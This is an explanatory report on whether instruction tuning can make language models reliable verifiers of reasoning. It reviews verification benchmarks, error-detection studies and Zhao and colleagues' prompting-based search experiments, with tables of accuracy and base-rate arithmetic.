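# Can instruction tuning make a language model a reliable verifier of reasoning?

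## What a reasoning verifier is, and the claim that instruction tuning could produce one

A reasoning verifier is a language model that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several attempts at a problem and to supply the reward when they train other models. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) found that the leading models of the time verified solutions poorly when simply asked to, and wrote that these limits "can be addressed with standard methods like instruction tuning". They also called the weakness "low-hanging fruit for post-training". Post-training is the further training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus.

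The claim about instruction tuning is a conjecture, because Zhao and colleagues trained no verifier. They studied how far a model can improve its answers by generating many and checking each one, using only prompts and mostly Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They found that models check badly by default but much better when a long prompt has them rewrite a solution as a theorem with lemmas, especially when the check is run up to fifty times per solution. They reasoned, roughly, that the ability must therefore already be in the model and that ordinary training should be able to make it the default.

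Researchers call the middle step elicitation. It means using prompts or extra computation to get a model to show an ability, without changing its weights. The step from elicitation to training is the doubtful one, because an ability that appears over fifty long readings of a solution may not appear in a single reading, and because somebody has to write or select the examples of good checking that training needs. But the output of the long prompts could itself supply those examples, so the conjecture is reasonable. When Zhao and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, the abstract still described "remarkably weak out-of-box verification capabilities".

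### Instruction tuning, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model fresh from its first training only continues text. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may continue with more questions about capitals. After instruction tuning it answers that the capital is Paris. To get there, developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good response and adjust the model's weights so that each token of the response (a word or piece of a word) becomes more probable given what came before it. In symbols, training minimises

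loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the instruction and yₜ is the response's token number t. The first training uses the same loss. The difference is that the tokens of the instruction no longer count towards it, so the model learns to write responses and not to write questions. Training a model in this way to reproduce given target outputs is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, and instruction tuning is SFT on instructions paired with good responses.

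Some authors define instruction tuning more broadly. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), a survey of the field, includes learning from human preferences as well as from demonstrations. If the term had this broad meaning in the 2025 sentence, the claim would cover most of post-training and be very hard to refute. If the term means only SFT, the claim predicts that a model trained on enough examples of good checking will check well, which an experiment can test.

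In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own output instead of being trained on a target text. A rule or another model assigns that output a reward, and the update makes higher-rewarded outputs more likely. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) applies RL to verification. It collects a model's own attempts at problems with known answers, labels each attempt right or wrong, and rewards the model when its verdict on an attempt matches the label. *LeanPRM* (2026), a verifier for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, was trained with 500 RL updates, each on 64 proofs.

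SFT penalises any departure from the target wording, even one that checks the solution equally well. RL lets the model find its own way of checking, but if the reward depends only on the verdict, a muddled critique that happens to reach the right verdict gets the full reward. Developers often combine the two methods. To check answers to scientific questions, for example, *SCI-Verifier* (2025) fine-tunes a small model on filtered reasoning from larger ones and then applies RL.

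Rejection-sampling fine-tuning lies between the two. A model writes many critiques of solutions whose correctness is known, and the developer discards the critiques with the wrong verdict and runs SFT on the rest. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) points out that many poor critiques survive this filter, because there are only two possible verdicts and a guess is right half the time.

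### Kinds of verifier and kinds of label

A scoring verifier gives a solution or a step a number, usually an estimated probability that it is correct, without written reasons. Training pushes the number towards 1 for correct solutions and towards 0 for incorrect ones. A generative verifier writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. It can also produce a score. For example, Zhang and colleagues end each critique with a yes-or-no question about correctness and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Either kind can therefore be used for best-of-N selection, which means generating N solutions and keeping the one the verifier scores highest.

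Zhang and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a school problem about a man who swaps cable television for streaming. Two of the services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying them together. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each" and prices the pair at $8 instead of $16. Their scoring verifier gave this solution 0.999. Their generative verifier went through the steps, marked the price of the pair as wrong, and gave a final score of 0.0015. They chose the example to showcase their method, so it doesn't show how often written checking helps. But the distinction matters for the 2025 claim because instruction tuning teaches a model to produce text, and only a generative verifier checks reasoning by writing text.

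Training also needs labels. An outcome label covers only the final answer, so a program can often assign it by comparing the answer with a key. A process label covers each step of the reasoning, so a person or a program has to read the steps. An outcome label marks a solution as correct even when the answer is right only because two errors cancel. Zhao and colleagues instructed the models they tested to look for such cases. Process labels are complicated too, because a wrong step does not always invalidate an argument. The mathematicians who graded proofs for *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had to separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip of notation that a reader could repair.

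The difficulty of verification depends heavily on what the verifier is given. In reference-based verification, as *AutoVerifier* (2026) defines it, the input includes a reference answer along with the question and the candidate response. The verifier then mostly has to recognise the same answer in another form, such as 3.5 for 7/2. Zhao and colleagues graded their own experiments this way, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the reference answers, agreed with human graders 99% of the time.

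Reference-free verification means checking reasoning without the correct answer or a reference solution. The term describes how the verifier is used, not how it was trained. The static detector in *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) was trained on labelled examples, but it counts as reference-free because it does not use the answer to the question it is checking. The 2025 claim concerns reference-free verification, which is harder than checking with a reference and is the task people face when they have a new problem and no answer key.

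### What a training record looks like

The record below is invented, but it has the same parts as the data that Zhang and colleagues used.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | A bakery sells rolls only in full bags of 6, at $3 a bag. A school needs 45 rolls. How much must it spend? |
| Flawed solution | 45 ÷ 6 = 7.5 bags. 7.5 × $3 = $22.50. The answer is $22.50. |
| Target critique | Step 1: the division is correct. Step 2: the bakery does not sell half bags, so the school has to buy 8. The cost is 8 × $3 = $24. The solution multiplies by 7.5 and gets too low a price. |
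| Verdict | Is the answer correct? No. |

The instruction contains the problem, the flawed solution and a request to check the solution step by step. The response contains the critique and the verdict, and only the response counts towards the loss. The record is useful because all the arithmetic in the solution is right, so a model that only recomputes products would accept the solution despite its flaw.

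A person or a model can write the critique. Zhang and colleagues used a model, and showed it a solution with the right final answer to help it find the faulty step. They left that solution out of the training record because the finished verifier would have to work without one.

A critique of the bakery solution could also reach "No" by faulting the division, even though the division is correct. Meta-verification guards against this by checking whether the faults a verifier reports exist and justify its verdict.

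### Measuring a verifier

Two rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects solutions. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid solutions it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid solutions it rejects. This report calls accepting an invalid solution a false acceptance and rejecting a valid one a false rejection, because papers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. Zhao and colleagues use "false positive" for a correct response marked wrong, while *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an incorrect response marked right.

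Neither rate means much alone. A verifier that accepts everything has a perfect TPR, and if nine in ten solutions happen to be valid it is also 90% accurate. The opposite failure occurs too. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checking programs that models write to grade the work of software agents. On one class of tasks the programs from GPT-5.6-sol let through none of the attacks in the test, but they accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. Kong and colleagues therefore report balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates:

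balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR).

It falls to zero if either rate does, so indiscriminate acceptance earns nothing.

Even both rates together do not tell a user how far to trust an acceptance. That also depends on the base rate p, the share of candidate solutions that are valid before anyone checks them:

share of accepted solutions that are valid = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)).

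Take a TPR of 0.794 and a TNR of 0.85, which Kong and colleagues measured for a trained proof verifier on 94 proofs. The balanced F1 is 0.82. For 1,000 candidate solutions, the two rates give these results:

| Valid candidates | Valid ones accepted | Invalid ones accepted | Accepted solutions that are valid | Rejected solutions that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 715 | 15 | 98% | 31% |
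| 500 | 397 | 75 | 84% | 80% |
| 100 | 79 | 135 | 37% | 97% |

The same verifier looks excellent in the top row and poor in the bottom row to someone who wants to rely on the solutions it accepts. It still helps in the bottom row, where it raises the share of valid solutions from 10% to 37%, but most of the solutions it accepts are invalid. Users should expect low base rates on problems that are hard for the solving model. More attempts do not fix this. Lu and colleagues show that if a system keeps generating solutions until the verifier accepts one, its accuracy approaches the share in the fourth column but does not exceed it. For 95% of accepted solutions to be valid in the bottom row, with the TPR unchanged, the verifier could accept only about one in 200 invalid solutions, but it accepts 30 in 200.

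The last column has the reverse problem: when most solutions are valid, most rejections are mistakes, and a reviewer who checks them will waste a lot of time. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of models that look for invented references in scientific papers, about 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms if 2% of references are fake.

All of this arithmetic holds the two rates fixed while the base rate moves. In practice harder problems probably change all three at once.

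### Three questions inside the claim

The 2025 sentence combines three questions that could have different answers. Can training improve a model's verification? If so, is SFT on ordinary data (labelled solutions and critiques like the one above) enough, or does the improvement depend on RL, expert graders or something else expensive? And is the resulting verifier reliable on problems and errors unlike those in its training, and at base rates its user cannot choose?

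There is some reason for optimism about the first question. Checking is easier than solving for some tasks, and the standard example is a completed Sudoku grid, though Lu and colleagues note that checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. The difference between how well a model can judge solutions and how well it can produce them is called the generation-verification gap. A yes to the first question would settle little about the others, because RL might succeed where SFT fails, and a verifier could improve a great deal and still belong in the bottom row of the table.

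Reliability matters most for scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI output they could not judge well unaided. A good verifier could point a reviewer to the one bad step in a proof too long or too advanced to check alone, but that reviewer would have trouble noticing when the verifier is wrong. The difficulty of judging advanced reasoning also affects the training data. Zhang and colleagues used model-written critiques partly because human ones become more expensive and harder to produce as models overtake people at reasoning.

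## How well models check reasoning when they have not been trained to

Zhao and colleagues suggested instruction tuning as a remedy for models' weakness at checking reasoning when they introduced a benchmark that measures it. Each entry has a question, a correct solution and an incorrect one. They picked the entries by hand from material left over from their search experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the questions range from school mathematics to logic puzzles. In one question, 4 daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the task is to find how many daps equal 42 baps. Both solutions work out that a dap is worth 21/20 of a bap. The correct solution then divides 42 by 21/20 and gets 40, while the incorrect one multiplies and gets 44.1.

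In the scoring task, a model sees the question and one solution and judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison task, it sees both solutions without their labels and has to pick the correct one. Comparison should be easier because the model can look for an error where the two solutions diverge. Both prompts were short and told the model to be careful, and the comparison prompt also suggested looking for disagreements, so the scores measure how well models do without much help.

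### A puzzle with an invented clue

The example that Zhao and colleagues print in full is a puzzle in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. It lists several dozen facts and statements, most of them irrelevant, and identifies the speakers by where they are, so a solver also has to match names to places. The question is whether Anika, Luna and Farid tell the truth. Four of the clues are enough:

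1. Quan tells the truth. The puzzle states this outright.
2. Farid says that Quan lies, so Farid is a liar.
3. Luna says that Farid lies, so Luna tells the truth.
4. Anika says that Luna tells the truth, so Anika tells the truth too.

The answer is therefore yes, yes, no. The incorrect solution also starts from Quan, but its next step is based on an invented clue, that Luna calls Quan a liar. None of Luna's five statements in the puzzle is about Quan. The invented clue looks much like real ones because Farid and another character do call Quan a liar. In the solution, this clue leads to the conclusions that Luna lies and that Anika, who vouches for Luna, also lies. Its answer is no, no, no.

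The inferences that follow the invented clue are valid, so a verifier that only checks whether each conclusion follows from the previous lines would accept the solution. A verifier could catch the error without specialist knowledge, either by checking that every clue the solution uses appears in the question or by testing the answer for consistency. If Luna and Farid were both liars, Luna's statement that Farid lies would be true, but liars in this puzzle never tell the truth.

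### Right answers from bad reasoning

The scoring task also has a separate set of "flawed" solutions, which reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In the published example, a person with seven equal bags of coins finds another bag of 53 and can then share all the coins equally among eight bags. The question asks for the smallest number of coins above 200 that the person could have had before the find. If each of the seven bags holds n coins, 7n + 53 must be divisible by 8, so n leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8. The flawed solution gets this remainder through two sign errors. It writes −n ≡ −3 (mod 8), where the right-hand side should be 3, and then concludes that n ≡ −3, which does not follow from what it wrote. The errors cancel, and the final answer of 203 is correct.

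A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers would accept this solution. Some human graders might too, because the solution later confirms that 203 + 53 = 256 is divisible by 8, but Zhao and colleagues count such errors as fatal.

### What the models scored

The table gives the share of correct solutions each model accepted, the shares of wrong and flawed solutions it rejected, and its accuracy in the comparison task, all for a single attempt.

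| Model | Correct accepted | Wrong rejected | Flawed rejected | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 22.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 33.3% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 80.0% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Random guessing | 80% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

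The random guesser in the last row accepts 80% of solutions regardless of their content. Whatever share a guesser accepts, its TPR and TNR add up to 100%. The sum is 107.5% for GPT-4o and 112.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These two models were too lenient, but they could also hardly tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A stricter threshold would probably have made them reject almost as many additional correct solutions as wrong ones. For o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, the sum is 168.8%.

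In the comparison task, GPT-4o was right 43.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. When Zhao and colleagues took the majority verdict of five attempts, its accuracy fell to 35.4%. They explain that voting averages out random noise, so a model that tends to pick the wrong solution picks it more consistently. Voting raised the accuracy of o1-preview, which tends to pick the correct solution, from 84.5% to 92%.

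These figures are weak evidence of how well models check ordinary solutions. The entries are unusually hard because they are left over from Gemini 1.5 Pro's searches, and Zhao and colleagues omitted that model from the table for this reason. The set is also small. After majority voting, every score on the flawed items is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests there were only nine. The gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o is too wide to be explained by sample size, but the two Gemini models' scores on flawed items, 53.3% and 60%, are too close to show that one is better.

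### Earlier studies found the same weakness

Zhao and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found that models overlook mistakes. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators without special expertise marked the first mistake in solutions to four of the five tasks, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.87% of the time.

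Asking models to check more did not reliably help. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing about each step separately, its accuracy at checking solutions rose from 65.33% to 90.67% on a task about tracking shuffled objects, but fell from 67.67% to 10.33% on logical deduction. Accuracy on solutions without mistakes dropped as the number of checks grew. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check is another chance to report an error that isn't there.

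They then told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it redo the solution from that step. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when they pointed it to a random step. In a small experiment, they also fine-tuned a smaller PaLM 2 model to find mistakes in four of the five tasks and tested it on the remaining one, holding out each task in turn. It beat the larger, prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five held-out tasks, but its best accuracy was 37.67%, and they estimated that useful correction needs roughly 60% to 70%.

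The other study, *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), looked at more realistic errors. Its benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 expert-labelled responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks: writing mathematics problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question has an answer. On the claim-checking task, one version of GPT-4 caught 6.8% of the errors in GPT-4's responses and Claude 3 Opus caught 38.6%. Human experts caught 95.5% on a smaller sample. On this task, that version of GPT-4 missed errors but never flagged a correct response.

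Kamoi and colleagues also found that small changes in a prompt's wording affected how many errors models caught. On average, twelve models caught about 17 percentage points more errors when asked to "detect errors" than when asked whether the response was valid, even though the definition of an error was the same. These changes hardly affected the strongest models. Majority voting and written evaluation steps did not improve detection. Open-source models often gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts.

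*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) concluded that models could not reliably locate the errors in a student's incorrect solution, even when shown a correct reference solution next to it.

### Tests of where the error is

It is easier to guess whether a solution is correct than to guess which step is wrong, so *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether verifiers can locate errors. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics. For each solution, the verifier has to name the earliest step that contains an error, or report that all the steps are correct.

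One of the problems asks for the angle n between 0° and 180° that has the same cosine as 568°. The solution subtracts 360° and correctly gets 208°. It then uses the identity cos θ = cos (180° − θ), which is false because the two cosines have opposite signs. This leads towards 28° instead of the correct answer, 152°. A verifier gets credit only if it points to the step with the false identity, rather than to a later step that is wrong only because of it. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error because it is often unclear whether a valid deduction from a false premise should count as correct.

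The ProcessBench score works like balanced F1, except that when a solution contains an error, a verifier must identify the wrong step to be counted as correct. When Zheng and colleagues released the benchmark in December 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and o1-mini 87.9. Scores fell on harder problems, but much less for o1-mini, the strongest model. GPT-4o's score dropped from 79.2 on the easiest set of problems to 53.5 on Omni-MATH, which contains Olympiad problems, while o1-mini's dropped from 93.2 to 82.4.

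A model from 2024 could thus locate most errors in competition mathematics without special training by the researchers. This is much better than o1-preview's 68.8% on Zhao and colleagues' wrong solutions might suggest, but the two tests use different solutions. Those in ProcessBench come from twelve open models, some of them quite weak, and were not selected for being hard to check. Zheng and colleagues also dropped about 30% of the solutions because their experts could not agree on a label, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

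Their annotation also showed that 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers to grade-school problems contained a faulty step. The share was 18.8% for MATH (a set of competition problems), 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. So on the hardest problems, about half of the solutions that outcome labels marked correct had faulty reasoning. Training a verifier on outcome labels would teach it to accept those solutions.

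*Hard2Verify* (2025) uses harder material and a stricter rule. Its problems come from very recent mathematical Olympiads, with a preference for open-ended ones, and its solutions come from the strongest models of the time, because such solutions are what verifiers will have to check in practice. A step counts as incorrect if it contains a mistake or builds on an earlier one. In the cosine example, the next step uses the true fact that the cosine of −28° equals the cosine of 28°, but it still counts as incorrect because it builds on the false identity. The rule copies competition marking, where only a fully correct solution gets full points. A verifier can't do well under this rule by checking each step in isolation, because it also has to track which earlier steps each step depends on.

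### Expert grades of 888 proofs

The most demanding of these tests is VerifierBench, the verification half of *AdvancedMathBench*, which Kong and colleagues published in July 2026. It is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name for software agents. It contains 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. Mathematicians with PhD-level training read each proof to the end, decided whether it was valid, and recorded the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, and their reasons.

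One proof concerns the classical result that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It shows that any curve satisfying a necessary condition for a minimum has constant curvature and must therefore be a circle, then concludes that the circle is the minimum. The expert marked this last step as fatal because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The conclusion is true and nearly every line is sound, so a reader can find the flaw only by noticing that the existence argument is missing. The expert marked a second error, a mix-up over the direction of a normal vector, as recoverable.

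Kong and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The verdict-only score measures whether the model correctly accepted or rejected the proof. For the rationale-checked score, another model, gpt-oss-120b, performs a form of meta-verification by comparing the verifier's reasons with the expert's notes. It agreed with experts 96.7% of the time on this task. The verifiers saw no reference solution.

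| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Balanced F1 | Invalid rejected, rationale-checked | Balanced F1, rationale-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 78.4 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
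| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 30.7 | 46.4 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |

All eleven models were better at accepting valid proofs than at rejecting invalid ones, but the size of the gap varied widely. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs and rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones, while GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting) accepted 78.9% and rejected 73.3%. If half of the candidate proofs are valid, 61% of the proofs that Claude Opus 4.8 accepts are valid, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5-xhigh. But Claude Opus 4.8 is right in 91% of its rejections, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5-xhigh. A reviewer who wants a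 few dependable warnings might therefore prefer Claude Opus 4.8, even though its balanced F1 is lower.

The imbalance can also vary for the same model from one set of proofs to another. On the 94 proofs that Kong and colleagues set aside to test a verifier they had trained, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 63.2% of valid proofs and rejected 80.0% of invalid ones, so it was too strict there.

The rationale-checked scores are lower, by an average of 12.3 points for rejecting invalid proofs. They are more generous than they look, because a rejection for poor reasons still earns half credit. When GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected an invalid proof, it earned about 0.75 of a point on average, which is the credit for finding the main error while missing others or adding some false complaints. Claude Opus 4.8 earned about 0.92. It rejected few proofs, but usually for the right reasons.

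### What the models missed

Kong and colleagues classified the mistakes of two of the verifiers, GPT-5.5-xhigh and the much weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B. The table shows the flaws in the invalid proofs that each one accepted.

| Flaw in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 |
| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
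| Calculation error | 15 | 32 |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| Anything else | 10 | 27 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

The stronger model missed fewer than half as many flaws, but in similar proportions across the different kinds. Unjustified leaps were by far the largest group for both models. In these, the proof asserts something that needs an argument without giving one, often with a word such as "clearly". The assertion may well be true, so recalculating it will not expose the problem. The verifier has to judge whether the proof should justify the step to a competent reader, as with the missing existence argument in the circle proof.

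GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as errors. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs. The instructions may have contributed to the strictness, since they told the verifiers to judge conservatively when a step was plausible but under-justified.

Some of the measured error comes from disagreement about what counts as a valid proof. Kong and colleagues count a proof as valid only if the experts found no errors, not even recoverable ones. When only the verdict is scored, overlooking a wrong reference to an earlier step therefore counts the same as overlooking a fatal gap. Such references account for 11 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 112 false acceptances, and many mathematicians would let them pass. The strict standard makes the rejection rates look somewhat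 worse than they are, but it can't explain most of the errors in the table, where leaps and incomplete arguments are the most common.

The selection of proofs also lowers the scores. Kong and colleagues had Intern-S2-Preview-35B check each candidate proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied. Like Zhao and colleagues' leftovers, these proofs are a good stress test, but they give a poor estimate of how often a verifier would fail on typical proofs. They may also be especially hard for Intern-S2-Preview-35B itself. The scores are for models available in July 2026, so newer ones may do better.

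### Why a low score does not point to a remedy

These benchmarks show that models miss many errors in difficult reasoning and have mostly erred towards acceptance, but they don't show why. A verifier that rejects only a third of invalid solutions may lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with the rest. It may also have the knowledge but read too superficially unless something makes it check more carefully, or it may detect the gaps but apply too low a standard. Instruction tuning could plausibly correct superficial reading or a low standard, because those are habits, but less plausibly missing knowledge, since a few thousand written critiques are unlikely to teach a model doctoral-level mathematics.

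There is some evidence for each explanation. Spotting the invented clue in the truth-teller puzzle requires no knowledge beyond the text of the question, so a model that misses it is probably reading superficially. The effect of wording that Kamoi and colleagues found suggests that standards matter, at least in weaker models. Standards can't fully explain GPT-4o's performance, though, because its verdicts on Zhao and colleagues' items were so close to chance. The decline in ProcessBench scores on harder problems is consistent with a lack of knowledge, but harder problems also have longer solutions that require more careful reading.

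The strong results of o1-preview and o1-mini might come from the extra reasoning they do before they answer or from greater mathematical ability, and comparing models on these benchmarks doesn't separate the two. Developers also don't publish everything they train their models on. The researchers did not train these models to verify, but the developers may have, in which case some of the later scores already include the effect of such training.

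Changing the prompt while keeping the weights fixed is a cleaner experiment. A prompt can make a model read more carefully or apply a higher standard, but it can't supply mathematics the model never learned unless that mathematics is in the prompt.

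## What prompting can draw out of a model without training

Zhao and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind with a search system that used the same verification prompts on every benchmark. The weights stayed fixed, so any improvement over a single answer came from abilities that Gemini 1.5 Pro already had.

### How the search works

For each question, the system goes through up to three stages:

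1. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes 200 candidate solutions.
2. The model checks each candidate 50 times, each time in a new conversation. It breaks the solution into lemmas (self-contained intermediate claims), derives the final answer from the lemmas, proves each lemma, looks for errors, and says whether the final answer is correct. The candidate's score is the share of favourable verdicts.
3. If the three best candidates score within five percentage points of one another and disagree on the answer, the model compares them in pairs. It looks for the places where two solutions diverge and decides which side is right, 100 times per pair. The candidate that wins the most pairings supplies the answer.

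Zhao and colleagues instruct the model to presume that a solution is correct while rewriting it, and to note doubtful steps for later. They think a loose chain of reasoning is good for finding an answer but hard to check, and that errors are easier to see in conventional mathematical writing.

They tested the system on MATH, on one of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), and on two parts of LiveBench, a benchmark designed to avoid questions that models saw in training. The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly.

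| Method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Most common of 200 answers | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Search without pairwise comparison | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Full search | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one answer | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

Majority voting is the most informative baseline, because it also uses 200 solutions but doesn't check them. The full search beat it on all four sets, by as much as 22 questions on LiveBench Reasoning. Increasing the number of solutions to 1,000 didn't close the gap, as majority voting then answered 3, 460, 120 and 73 questions correctly. But each figure comes from a single run, so the seven extra MATH questions are weak evidence.

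The comparison with o1-preview is less clear than the table suggests. The table uses published scores for o1-preview. When Zhao and colleagues ran the model themselves, it scored 26% on AIME instead of 44%, and 77% on LiveBench Reasoning instead of 67%. The full search scored 69% on LiveBench Reasoning, which is above o1-preview's published score but below the score they measured. Also, o1-preview answered each question only once.

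The search is also expensive. One check of an AIME solution takes about 13,000 tokens, so 200 × 50 checks take 130 million, or about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Dropping weak candidates after ten checks reduces this to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier reduces it to $12. But Flash was a worse verifier. When it checked the larger model's solutions, the system got 456 MATH questions right, fewer than majority voting got without any checking.

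### One correct solution in 200

One of the AIME questions asks how many triples of non-negative integers (a, b, c) satisfy a + b + c = 300 and

a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000.

Given the first condition, the second is equivalent to (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers must be 100 and the other two add up to 200. There are 201 such triples for each of the three positions. This counts (100, 100, 100) three times, so the total is 603 − 2 = 601.

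Only one of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1, probably because they found only the triple (100, 100, 100). Majority voting therefore returns 1. The search gave the correct solution a score of 0.98 and gave each of the 124 a score of 0.36 or lower.

This question suits a verifier because a single counterexample refutes the most common answer. The triple (0, 100, 200) satisfies both conditions, which a model can confirm by simple arithmetic without knowing how to reach 601.

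The runner-up answer, 6, is more worrying. Eleven solutions gave it, and it scored 0.76, meaning that 38 of 50 checks accepted a wrong solution, while 49 of 50 accepted the correct one. A verifier that read each of these two solutions once would have accepted both about three times in four. Repeating the checks revealed the difference between the solutions, but a single check was not reliable.

### Where the gain came from

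Zhao and colleagues ran two ablations, each removing one component of the system to see how much it contributed. Without pairwise comparison, the search's result on MATH fell from 467 to 457, slightly below majority voting. This happened because the scores hardly separated the leading candidates, with the top three on MATH averaging nearly 90%. Comparison mattered much less on LiveBench Reasoning, where the search gained 19 of its 22 extra questions without it.

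The second ablation removed the step that rewrites each solution as a theorem and lemmas. Zhao and colleagues tested several prompts on 1,080 solutions to hard MATH questions and 120 solutions to AIME questions. They checked each solution 20 times and rejected it if the number of checks that found a mistake exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold to balance false acceptances against false rejections. The table lists their "false positives" as false rejections.

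| Prompt | MATH, false rejection | MATH, false acceptance | AIME, false rejection | AIME, false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 14% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| Shortened | 17% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| No rewriting | 16% | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Pieces checked in separate conversations | 19% | 23% | 11% | 14% |

Removing the rewriting raised the error rates by one or two points on MATH and by four or five on AIME. The AIME solutions answer only six different questions, so a few solutions to a single question could account for the difference. Rewriting may help, but these results give little reason to think it helps much.

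This weakens the contrast behind the claim about instruction tuning, that models check badly by default but well when prompted properly. The bad scores on Zhao and colleagues' benchmark came from other models checking unusually hard solutions, while the good scores came from Gemini 1.5 Pro checking more ordinary ones. The rewriting ablation comes closest to comparing prompts on the same model and solutions, and it found a small difference. But even the prompt without rewriting was long and demanding, so a short one might have done much worse.

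Part of the gain came from the candidates themselves. Zhao and colleagues looked at questions with at least one correct candidate and kept the number of checks per candidate fixed. Accuracy rose as the pool grew, even though there were more wrong solutions that could fool the verifier. They call this implicit scaling and explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also rigorous and easy to check. This helps someone who only wants the answer, but not a reviewer who has to judge one particular solution.

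### Other ways to prompt a check

An older method works backwards from the answer. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had a model produce several answers to a question. They then added each answer to the question as a fact, hid one of the original numbers, and had the model try to recover it. Suppose Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has. If the 10 is hidden, the model can recover it from Adam's 8 and the correct answer, 2, but with a wrong answer of 18 it should get 26. The method picks the answer that most often lets the model recover the hidden numbers.

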